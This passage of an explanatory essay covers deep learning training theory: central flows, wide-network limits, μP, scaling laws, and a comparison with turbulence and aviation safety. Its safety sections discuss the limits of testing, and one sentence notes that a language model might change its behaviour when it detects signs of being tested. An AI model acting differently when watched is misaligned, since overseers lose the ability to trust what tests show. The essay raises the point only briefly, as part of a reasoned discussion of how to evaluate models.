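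*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes one such run with a small image network called a Vision Transformer. The sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900. The parameters then swung back and forth in the most curved direction, further each time, until the loss began to rise. The sharpness then dropped quickly below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle started again.

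The drop happens because the swings themselves push the network towards flatter regions. Imagine a valley whose walls become steeper or gentler along its length, with loss ½S(y)x², where x is the position across the valley and y the position along it. The slope along the valley is

∂L/∂y = ½x² S′(y)

If x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, its average is zero, but x² is 0.01 at every step. Each step therefore also moves y towards the part of the valley where S is smaller. The usual analysis of gradient descent leaves out this effect because it uses only the first and second derivatives of the loss, and the effect depends on how the curvature changes.

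Proofs exist for simple cases. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function that behaves this way and used a proof to explain why training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. They note that many better-known examples, including two-layer networks, often end further from 2/η.

### Central flows

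Following each swing is difficult. Even with a single oscillating direction, the motion is very sensitive to the starting point, and several directions together are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore set out to predict only the average path. They split the parameters into a local time average and an oscillation, as Reynolds split a velocity:

wₜ = w̄ₜ + xₜu

Here u is the most curved direction and xₜ is the displacement along it, which averages to zero. Expanding the gradient around the average position gives

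∇L(wₜ) ≈ ∇L(w̄ₜ) + xₜS(w̄ₜ)u + ½xₜ²∇S(w̄ₜ)

The middle term produces the swings and averages to zero. The last term contains a square, so it survives. Writing σ² for the average of xₜ², and w for the smooth average path, they obtained

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The averaged equation does not determine σ², just as Reynolds's equations do not determine the Reynolds stress. Cohen and colleagues found it from the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Along the average path, the sharpness changes at the rate

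dS/dt = η⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ − ½ησ²‖∇S‖²

where the angle brackets now mean a dot product. The first term is progressive sharpening and the second is the flattening effect of the oscillations. They must cancel if the sharpness is to stay constant, which requires

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

Suppose there are two parameters, the downhill direction −∇L is (3, 4), and ∇S is (0, 2). The dot product is 8 and ‖∇S‖² is 4, so σ² = 2 × 8/4 = 4. The extra term cancels the second component, so the parameters move by η(3, 0) and the sharpness does not change. The loss now falls at a rate of 9η instead of 25η. In general, the loss along the average path never rises, and it never falls faster than it would without the oscillations.

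When several directions oscillate at once, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Three conditions determine this matrix: no curvature may rise above 2/η, only directions at that limit may oscillate, and no variance may be negative. The resulting equation is the central flow. If the sharpness is below 2/η, the extra term vanishes and the equation becomes gradient flow, dw/dt = −η∇L, the smooth version of gradient descent.

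In the Vision Transformer run, a second direction reached the limit at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual parameters throughout, while gradient flow drifted increasingly far from them. The predicted variances matched the measured ones, even though the individual swings looked erratic. Cohen and colleagues could use these variances to predict the average training loss. When one direction oscillates, the average loss exceeds the loss along the central flow by σ²/η.

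They tested the method on six kinds of network. Three classified 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 collection, and three learned to sort sequences of eight numbers. The predictions generally stayed accurate over long runs. They were less accurate at higher learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with abrupt components such as ReLU, a function that is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. They were also often less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error.

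Researchers can also use the equations to test explanations. The central flow for RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser, contains a similar curvature term. When Cohen and colleagues removed that term, the path entered sharper regions, where the optimiser had to take smaller steps, and the loss fell more slowly. RMSProp's speed therefore depends partly on its tendency to avoid sharp regions, an effect that is hard to see in its update rule.

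The derivation is informal and relies on the experimental finding that the sharpness stays near its limit. It covers training on all the examples at every step, without the random batches or momentum that engineers normally use. Computing a central flow also takes far more computation than training the network, because it requires repeatedly recalculating the largest curvatures and how they change. Cohen and colleagues expect the approximation to hold for large networks too, since the edge of stability looks much the same in them, but they lacked the computing power to check.

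The method also takes the loss function as given and doesn't use the fact that it comes from a neural network. It therefore doesn't explain why training increases the sharpness, or how avoiding sharp regions affects the abilities the network learns.

### Networks that can be solved exactly

To say what a network learns, theorists have had to simplify the network itself. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another, with no other operations in between. The two-parameter network above is the smallest example. Let it aim for an output of s instead of 1, start with a = b, and call their product p. Under gradient flow, with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time,

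dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

While p is small, it grows exponentially, but the change is barely noticeable at first. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. A network with a single weight w obeys dw/dt = s − w and has no such delay. The table shows how long each takes to reach half of s, starting from p = 0.001 or w = 0.

| Target s | Two layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
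| 0.3 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that larger deep linear networks can behave like many such pairs side by side, each with its own target, but only if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting weights line up with the task. The network then learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later, in separate bursts. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

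The two-parameter network also has a conserved quantity, a² − b², which stays constant under gradient flow because doubling a and halving b leaves the output the same. Such symmetries also exist in nonlinear networks, where they lead to similar conservation laws. Real training uses finite steps and random batches, which break these laws only slightly.

A deep linear network can compute only what a single linear layer could, because a product of matrices is another matrix. Studying one can show how depth affects the order of learning, but not how a network learns to recognise a cat.

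A different simplification makes the network very wide. Take n pairs of weights, each weight starting at random near 1 or −1, and let the output be

f(x) = (1/√n)(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ)x

Changing the output by about 1 requires each weight to move by only about 1/√n, because all n terms can change in the same direction. The products of two such changes then add up to about 1/√n. With n = 10,000, each weight moves by about 1 per cent, and leaving out the products causes an error of about 1 per cent. As n goes to infinity, the error vanishes and the output depends linearly on the changes in the weights.

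Theorists can solve the training equations in this limit, even for networks that are nonlinear in their inputs. The solution depends on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel stays fixed in an infinitely wide network, so theorists can calculate in advance how well the network will do on new examples.

When the kernel stays fixed, the network's internal representations hardly change, and researchers call this kind of training "lazy". Ordinary networks develop new features during training, such as detectors for particular shapes, and theories based on the fixed kernel often overestimate how many examples these networks need.

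Replacing 1/√n with 1/n in the formula avoids the problem. Each weight must then change by an amount comparable to its own size, however wide the network is, and the network can learn features. Scaling down the output has the same effect at finite width. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When they scaled its output down by a factor of ten, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. When they scaled the output up by a factor of thirty, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved.

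The equations for this second limit are much harder to solve. Some models that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs have exact solutions, but each covers a special case, and no common method connects them.

### Tuning a large network on a small one

The theory of wide networks has nevertheless produced a tool that engineers use. The learning rate and the width are hyperparameters, settings chosen before training. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider. Without the tool, engineers would have to search for it again at each size, which is very expensive for the largest models.

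In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how a network's starting weights and learning rates should change with its width so that even an infinitely wide network learns features. They called this the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. Under μP the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the width grows, so one can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) reports that this worked for language models of the scale of GPT-3, and that researchers conjectured the main reason was feature learning in the infinite-width limit.

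For the method to work at ordinary widths, the best learning rate has to settle quickly as the network gets wider, and an infinite-width argument alone does not show that it does. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it settles quickly because a few statistics of the network do too, but they say the theory does not yet fully account for the method's success.

The method has limits in practice. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent work finds that transfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it requires adjusting weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a network 128 units wide and 12 layers deep on small images, then applied μP's rules to networks for ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. For most of the weights, these rules divide the learning rate by the factor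 by which width grows, so a network four times as wide gets 0.0007 instead of 0.0028. The settings carried over to wider networks of the same depth, but a much deeper network fit even its training examples poorly, which is consistent with the theory because it covers only width.

Researchers extending the theory to very deep networks can keep them stable by dividing each layer's contribution by either the number of layers or the square root of that number. The two choices lead to different results in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and nobody yet knows which better describes real transformers.

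### Scaling laws

The most useful regularity in deep learning came from measurement. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss of language models on new text falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. For data, such a law has the form

L(D) = E + B/D^α_D

where D is the amount of data, E is the loss that remains however much data there is, and B and α_D come from fitting the measurements. The exponent has large practical consequences. If α_D is 0.1, halving the part of the loss above E takes about a thousand times as much data. If it is 0.2, it takes 32 times as much.

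These laws help engineers decide how to divide computation between model size and data. Training takes computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters N times the amount of data D. If the loss falls with the same exponent in both, it is best to increase N and D in equal proportion, so a hundred times the computation should go to ten times the parameters and ten times the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues likewise recommended increasing data in proportion to parameters.

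*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that these "laws" lack the centuries of precise measurement behind the laws of physics, and that their exponents need not be universal. Simon and colleagues add that the exponents do not seem to be the simple fractions that dimensional analysis might give.

Most explanations start from power laws in the data. Suppose that the data contain many separate patterns, and that the k-th most common one appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1. After D examples, the network has probably met the patterns for which Dk^(−α) is at least about 1, which means those up to rank D^(1/α). If it learns these and none of the others, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rarer patterns:

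(D^(1/α))^(1−α) = D^(−(α−1)/α)

The exponent is therefore α_D = (α − 1)/α. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) compares this formula with measurements at five values of α.

| α | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

The average error is only about 0.015, but all the measured values are above the predictions and the largest gap is at the largest α, so the formula probably leaves out something small. Applying it to ordinary text would also require identifying the patterns and measuring how common each one is.

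*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two measurable properties of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two words weakens with the distance between them. The other is how quickly the next word becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text.

A rough argument shows how these could fix an exponent. If correlations fall as n^(−β) with distance n, and random error in measuring them from D words is about D^(−1/2), then D words reveal correlations up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ), the loss above its minimum falls as

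(D^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues report that their formula has no free parameters and closely matches the measured laws for two types of language model trained from scratch on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. They describe it as the first theory to predict such exponents for modern language models trained on natural text. The formula applies only when data are the limiting factor, so it does not predict how loss depends on the number of parameters. Simon and colleagues consider it progress but say that no theory yet predicts the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

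*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a power law for neural networks but not its exponent. It starts from Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It then derives how the number of different words grows with the length of a text, how much the earlier part of a text reveals about what follows, and finally the scaling law for networks.

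*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead proposes that the exponents depend on general features of the system, such as the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities. Details of the data and the architecture would change only coefficients such as B. The measurements in *Effective Frontiers* are hard to reconcile with a single exponent for every network, since α_D more than doubled as the data changed. The proposal could still be right for large language models if they all belong to one class that shares an exponent. A direct test would be to train the same model on texts with clearly different values of β and γ and see whether the exponent changes.

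Even a correct theory of the exponents would explain little about particular abilities, because the loss curve alone doesn't show which ability the network will learn next. In the pattern model with α = 1.5, the network learns the 10,000 most common patterns from a million examples and about 46,000 from ten million. The total loss falls smoothly, although the network learns each pattern at a definite point. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* mentions a similar view of real networks, in which a smooth loss curve hides many small jumps.

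### Is a general theory on the way?

Simon and 13 colleagues think these results are the beginnings of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the training rule and predict averages, such as the loss or the typical size of the weights, without following every parameter. They accept that existing theory has little influence on engineers' daily work, but point out that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop and that large networks are recent.

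Much of the programme rests on the Discretization Hypothesis, which treats a real network as a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. Finite size would then save computation but generally make the network perform worse. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or even stated it precisely. Its proponents say it would be false if finite size brought some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

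*Quick paper review*, a LessWrong post, is not convinced that there will be such a theory, and finds the case that it would be broad and useful weaker than the case that some theory will emerge. The post says the field has mostly explained facts that people already knew. It treats μP as the main exception, but argues that people can also find μP's rules by experiment or from simple models. It also cites conversations with engineers who said the theory had not helped them with large language models. This is a fair description of current practice, but a rule that people could have found by trial and error is still worth explaining, because the explanation indicates where the rule should fail. The theory behind μP covers width but not depth, and *Weight Scale Rebalancing* found that the transfer broke down across depth.

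In a comment under the review, a reader suggested that the theory has had trouble with the largest models because it lacks a theory of data. The author replied that the learning process must matter too, but cited a 2016 result that makes the data hard to ignore. Networks can learn to reproduce random labels. If someone labels pictures "cat" or "dog" by tossing a coin, gradient descent can still fit the training set, but what the network learns is useless for new pictures. The training rule is the same when the labels are real, so it can't by itself explain why networks trained on real labels do well on new pictures. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of training needs a theory of the structure in data, which they list among their open problems.

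The review also objects that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned. For example, Simon and colleagues describe neural collapse, in which a classifier's internal representations of each class gather tightly around one point near the end of training, and these points are equally far apart. Theorists have explained this arrangement, but it is the same whether the classes are animals or handwritten digits, so it doesn't show how the network tells them apart. Simon and colleagues leave that question mainly to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, with learning mechanics as the physics beneath it. They hope that their theory will explain how the mechanisms form during training.

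## Does neural network training resemble turbulence?

Neural network training and the flow of water through a pipe both follow known rules, but people mostly find out what happens by trying it. Few writers have compared the two directly. The clearest published comparison is a short passage in which Simon and colleagues liken hyperparameters to the Reynolds number. They write that calculating the path of a turbulent fluid is extremely difficult, but that it is still very helpful to know quickly whether a flow will be turbulent and what effect a wider pipe or a faster flow would have. They want similarly coarse knowledge of learning rates and network sizes.

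Colloquium slides from the Arnold Sommerfeld Center in Munich call turbulence a key to understanding nonlinear systems with many strongly interacting parts far from equilibrium, a description that would also fit training. *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (2023) applies the same statistics to images of turbulent flow and to CIFAR-10 photographs, so it compares turbulence with the data rather than with the learning. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) does study learning. It finds that the parameters can wander faster than in an ordinary random walk, where the mean square distance grows in proportion to time, and attributes this to a fractal loss landscape. Two dust grains in K41 turbulence also move apart faster than in a random walk, but so do particles in many unrelated systems.

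Physicists have more often compared networks with magnets. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* explains that the network John Hopfield studied in the 1980s has the same mathematical form as a spin glass, a magnet in which the atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. Engineers and safety researchers tend to compare networks with machines. An undated personal blog post, *Why is our understanding of Deep Learning so shallow?*, reports that comparisons with aerospace engineering come up constantly, and Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses the steam engine as an analogy.

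Nobody seems to have published a fuller comparison of training with turbulence. The verdicts in the next table are therefore new, based on the results in the earlier sections, and specialists have not reviewed them.

| Feature | Turbulence | Network training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | The Navier–Stokes equations | The update rule in the program | Alike |
| Nonlinearity | The velocity multiplies itself | The weights multiply one another | Alike |
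| Many interacting parts | Up to 3.5 × 10¹³ grid points in a simulation | Hundreds of billions of weights | Alike |
| Closure | Averaging leaves unknown stresses | Central flows supply the missing average if every step uses all the data | Unlike |
| Power laws | Nearly the same exponents in very different flows | Exponents that change with the data | Unlike |
| Universality | Small eddies behave alike in very different flows | Networks of different design often learn similar things | Unknown |
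| Solvable limits | Honey, Kraichnan's dye | Linear networks, infinite width | Alike |
| Cost of simulation | Grows as Re³, beyond reach for most real flows | The training run is itself the computation | Unlike |

Training and turbulence both have an exact rule, nonlinearity and many interacting parts, but so do the weather, star clusters and window glass, so these shared features are weak evidence of a resemblance. A more useful comparison is closure, which means finding a formula for the missing term in an averaged equation. In training, the sharpness stays near 2/η, and this extra condition gives a formula for the missing term. Turbulence has no known equivalent of that condition. However, engineers train with random batches, and theorists have extended the method to those only in special cases.

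Engineers can try to change the exponent in a neural scaling law by choosing which examples to train on, whereas turbulence's ζ₂ doesn't depend on which water they pump. *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, calls today's scaling laws unsustainable because the loss falls so slowly, and proposes to beat them by selecting data according to a theory from statistical mechanics.

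Whether neural network training shows universality is unknown, because the evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Simon and colleagues describe image generators of different designs that produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. They also cite evidence that the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as the language models improve, but they add that this apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure used. Turbulence researchers, by contrast, agree on how to define a structure function.

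Training also lacks the steady state that turbulence can reach. A tap that runs for a minute goes through thousands of eddy turnovers under the same conditions, and K41 describes the averages of that steady state. A training run passes through each stage only once, so researchers have to train many networks to get comparable averages.

### A Reynolds number for training?

The nearest thing to dynamic similarity in training is probably the linear scaling rule. If an engineer doubles both the learning rate η and the batch size b, and halves the number of steps n, the network follows nearly the same path. A short calculation shows why. The gradient from a random batch equals the true gradient plus an error with variance s²/b. As long as the true gradient hardly changes over n steps, the parameters drift by nη times the gradient, and the errors add up to a variance of

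nη²s²/b = (nη)(η/b)s²

The rule changes neither the drift nor the variance, which depend only on nη and the ratio η/b. For example, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 100 should lead to almost the same place as 5,000 steps at 0.2 with batches of 200, and both runs use a million examples. For adaptive optimisers, theorists argue that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size instead.

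The ratio η/b resembles the Reynolds number, Re, in that it replaces two quantities with one. But this substitution fails when steps are so large that the gradient changes a lot within a few of them. Re is the only parameter left in the rescaled Navier–Stokes equations, whereas η/b is one hyperparameter among many. And nobody has found a value of η/b that separates two kinds of training as clearly as Re = 2,040 separates turbulence that dies out in a pipe from turbulence that spreads.

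### Eddies forget and networks remember

A pipe's shape, wall roughness, inlet flow and Re determine the averages of the turbulent flow inside it. A description of a training run must include the data, which may be trillions of words, and no one knows how to summarise them in a few numbers. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network needs millions of weights. They conclude that networks are far easier to understand through the code than through the weights. This is right about the training process, but the code alone isn't enough to work out what the network has learned, since the same code trained on other pictures would produce different weights.

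A flow also depends on its surroundings, but Kolmogorov's K41 theory gets around this by assuming that small eddies don't depend on how the pump or the wind stirred the fluid. No such assumption works for a network, which would be useless if its weights kept no trace of the training examples. This is the most serious difference between the two cases, because that assumption made a theory of small eddies possible.

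The difference would matter less if all natural data had the same structure. Natural data must share some structure, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Simon and colleagues list candidates, such as power laws in the spectra of images and sounds, and Zipf's law in text. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* calls the question important but reports no satisfying theory of data so far. The closest attempt it mentions assumes that the right answer depends on a single direction in the input, a much simpler structure than that of a page of prose. Shared structure could explain why one method can learn both French and chess, but not what a particular network learned from a particular set of documents.

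### Inspecting and rerunning a network

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, which makes networks look easier to study than a fluid in a tidal channel, where a probe measures one point at a time. Physicists have had complete access to simulated turbulence since 1972. That access helps them test explanations, but it hasn't been enough for them to derive the exponents ζ_p.

Rerunning is also less informative than it sounds. With the same starting weights, the same order of examples and exact control of the arithmetic, a training run repeats itself perfectly. The trouble begins when something differs slightly. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, studied how close two starting points must be for the runs to end in the same place. They began with a network of only four weights, trained on eight examples at a high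 learning rate. Its two neurons may end up identical or exact opposites of each other, or the weights may grow without limit. For two starting points at most ε apart, the chance of different outcomes was

f(ε) ∝ ε^0.08

Halving that chance requires starting points about 2^(1/0.08), or nearly 6,000, times closer together. Better measurements therefore hardly improve the prediction of which outcome will occur, whereas in an ordinary chaotic system they extend the forecast by a definite time. Ly and Gong attribute this to "riddled" basins, in which every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different one.

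They then trained about 500,000 larger networks. In their main example, they trained a 12-layer network on handwritten digits with half of the labels corrupted. The exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude, so bringing the starting points closer had no measurable benefit. The pattern also appeared without corrupted labels, and when they compared the networks' behavior instead of their weights. The evidence from these larger networks is consistent with riddled basins but does not prove that they exist, and the networks are small compared with current language models.

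This can be consistent with the finding that different networks learn similar things. Two runs of the same tap have different velocity records but nearly the same averages. Similarly, two training runs might agree on most inputs but differ on some, and those could be the inputs that matter for safety.

A clearer advantage is that engineers can redesign a network to make it easier to understand, whereas physicists can't change the Navier–Stokes equations. For instance, engineers can use μP so that the best learning rate stays stable as the network grows. If a theory covers only certain designs, engineers can choose to build those, but because of competition they will do so only if those designs perform about as well as the others.

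### Being built for a purpose

Unlike turbulence, a neural network is designed for a purpose, which is to lower its loss. Engineers discard designs that fail to train, so the ones they keep may be more regular than an arbitrary nonlinear system with as many parts. Because a network has a purpose, researchers can also ask questions that make no sense for an eddy, such as what a component is for.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. Some models contain several independent clusters of components that do the same job. When researchers switch off one part, other parts may change and take over its function, which makes it hard to find out what the first part did. A low loss guarantees only that the model as a whole works on the training examples,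 not that its mechanism is orderly, let alone that it does what its designers wanted.

### What kind of knowledge does safety need?

K41 predicts how much the velocities at two nearby points typically differ, but not where the next gust will be. A theory of averages for training might similarly predict a language model's loss and the typical size of its weights, but not whether that model would help someone build a weapon or whether it pursues some aim of its own. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, concerns how a particular model behaves in these ways.

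It is also about rare events, which K41 describes worst. Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a model misbehaves on a fraction q of prompts, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is about e^(−qn), which falls to 5 per cent when qn is 3. So 10,000 tests without misbehaviour rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. At 100 million prompts a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures a day. Even this limit assumes that users send the same sort of prompts as testers.

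Hoogland argues from the history of steam engines that people needed a scientific understanding of the machine to prevent disasters. But the example also shows that theory doesn't replace inspection. According to thermodynamics, an engine working between 450 and 300 kelvin can turn at most a third of its heat into work, since 1 − 300/450 is one third. Someone still has to inspect a particular boiler to find out whether it has a cracked seam, although physics explains why a crack is dangerous and what to look for.

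Singular learning theory, which Hoogland proposes, aims to be more specific by relating the training data to the structures that form inside a model. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he observes that every alignment technique people use in practice looks like an ordinary deep learning technique with different data. Training on example conversations, for instance, works like training on internet text. If so, the data determine a model's values as well as its abilities. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) likewise argues that alignment requires a deep understanding of how data shape internal structure and how that structure shapes behaviour in new situations. Neither the Reynolds number nor K41 offers a template for such a theory, because both succeed by leaving such details out.

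Simon and colleagues make the more limited claim that a theory of averages could give regulators clearer terms, which would help because a technology that nobody can describe is difficult to regulate. Researchers could also use the theory to test assumptions that interpretability research takes for granted, such as that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity, or that a behaviour can be traced to a few components. If such an assumption fails in large models, inspectors who rely on it could miss what they are looking for. Testing these assumptions seems the most realistic way for a general theory to improve safety soon.

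### Does aviation offer a way round?

Aircraft became safe while turbulence remained unexplained. Simon and colleagues recall that people developed aeroplanes by trial and error, and that aerodynamic theory came later and improved the designs. The blog post on deep learning suggests that this kind of engineering, with heavy use of simulation, may be the most people can hope for with neural networks. If it is enough for airliners, it is fair to ask why AI should need more.

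Much of aviation's success comes from dynamic similarity, which engineers use to determine when test results from a small model will apply to the full-size wing. μP lets researchers reuse a small network's best learning rate on a wider one, but the wider network does not behave like a scaled-up copy of the small one. It reaches a lower loss because it has learned more, and the additional abilities are what a safety test would need to find.

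In the pattern model of scaling laws with α = 1.5, for example, a network learns the pattern of rank k after about k^1.5 examples. If a dangerous ability has rank 30,000, it appears after about 5.2 million examples, and a test at one million would not detect it. Between those two points, the loss above its minimum falls smoothly by about 42 per cent, so the loss curve does not show when the ability appears.

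Researchers also call abilities that appear only in large models "emergent". Such abilities make small-scale tests less reliable. The term causes confusion because it has an older meaning in the study of complex systems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, distinguishes the two meanings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses the older one, in which a few effective variables can replace a detailed mechanism, as averages do for a gas. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to predict.

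Besides testing scale models, aviation engineers test full-size parts and fly the finished aircraft before it carries passengers. Developers can likewise test the full-size network before releasing it. Civil aviation rules also add a safety margin, generally requiring an airframe to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. This works because load can be measured and a larger load is worse. There is no agreed measure of how hard a prompt pushes a model towards misbehaviour, so developers can't set a comparable margin. Unlike airflow, a language model might also change its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested.

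Aviation therefore shows that a technology can sometimes be made safe before there is a fundamental theory. It supports testing and gradual release, and gives some reason to look for better similarity rules, but it doesn't show that AI already has the rules and measures that made testing in aviation trustworthy. In Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University calls trying to make AI systems better or safer without knowing how they work "a ridiculous thing to ask ourselves to do".

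### Physics, biology or neither

Simon and colleagues expect a theory that looks like physics, but they don't claim that it would cover everything. In their scheme, learning mechanics is the physics and mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and there is also room for a psychology, the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, Jamie Simon describes the physics as more distant from the meaning of what a model computes. By this account, the physics, which is the level people most want to succeed, is furthest from the questions that alignment researchers ask.

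Many interpretability researchers consider biology the better guide. *Interpretability through two lenses*, a post on LessWrong, describes the mainstream approach as dissecting a model into small components, much as a biologist maps the pathways in a cell. The comparison is partly apt because people grow large models more than they engineer them, and the duplicated parts and self-repair in language models look more like results of growth than of design. The post itself argues for an approach closer to physics, which would look for simple principles that hold across models. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) recommends first sorting models' behaviour into categories that could guide the search for mechanisms.

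For alignment, biology is currently a more useful comparison than turbulence. Doctors treat patients by examining them, without deriving the body from chemistry. But examining a system and developing a theory of it need not compete. The variables in the predator–prey theory of pipe turbulence, for example, came from a close look inside simulated flow.

Sceptics have doubted both approaches for years. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) reported that some people considered interpretation impossible, despite new tools that resembled those of biology. The blog post on deep learning adds that the outlook is grim if networks work like brains, which neuroscientists still understand poorly, although it notes that researchers can read and change every connection in a network. Ly and Gong provide better support for scepticism because they measured a limit, but that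 limit applies to predicting how an individual run will end. It does not rule out a theory of averages, just as Lorenz's horizon does not rule one out for turbulence, and researchers can still examine a network after training.

### What one case can say about time

The equations of fluids are 181 years old and turbulence remains unexplained, but this one case can't support the conclusion that a theory of deep learning may also take centuries. People chose turbulence for the comparison because it is famously unsolved, which means they selected for a long wait. A list of physical problems chosen without regard to the outcome would include critical points in magnets, where Wilson's method followed Kadanoff's idea by five years.

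Even within fluid mechanics, the wait depends on the question.

| What people wanted to derive | Derivation | Years after Stokes's equations of 1845 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-power law for narrow tubes | About 1860 | 15 |
| Onset of vortices between rotating cylinders | 1923 | 78 |
| Four-fifths law | 1941 | 96 |
| Threshold of 2,040 in a pipe | None | More than 181 |
| Exponents ζ_p | None | More than 181 |

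Some explanations of training have come more quickly than explanations of turbulence. Central flows appeared three years after the 2021 report on the edge of stability. The first formula for the data exponents of modern language models came six years after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, though it covers only some settings. But these may have been the easy questions, as flow in a narrow tube was in the study of fluids.

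A theory of training could take less time to find than a theory of turbulence. Experiments are easy to run and exact, far more people work on the problem than worked on fluids in the nineteenth century, and AI systems can now help. The University of Chicago's *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question* describes how researchers worked on the closure problem by asking an AI model to write its own equations for how large and small eddies affect one another. Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from scientists who work with AI, and doubt that AI will suddenly solve deep learning theory alone.

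On the other hand, the physics of water has not changed since Stokes, while engineers replace their network designs every few years, so a theory could be correct and still describe a kind of network that people no longer build. Simon and colleagues concede that the mysteries of deep learning are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago. They still expect a theory to be able to answer their list of ten open questions within the next decade, by about 2036. One of these questions is whether anyone can predict scaling exponents in advance.
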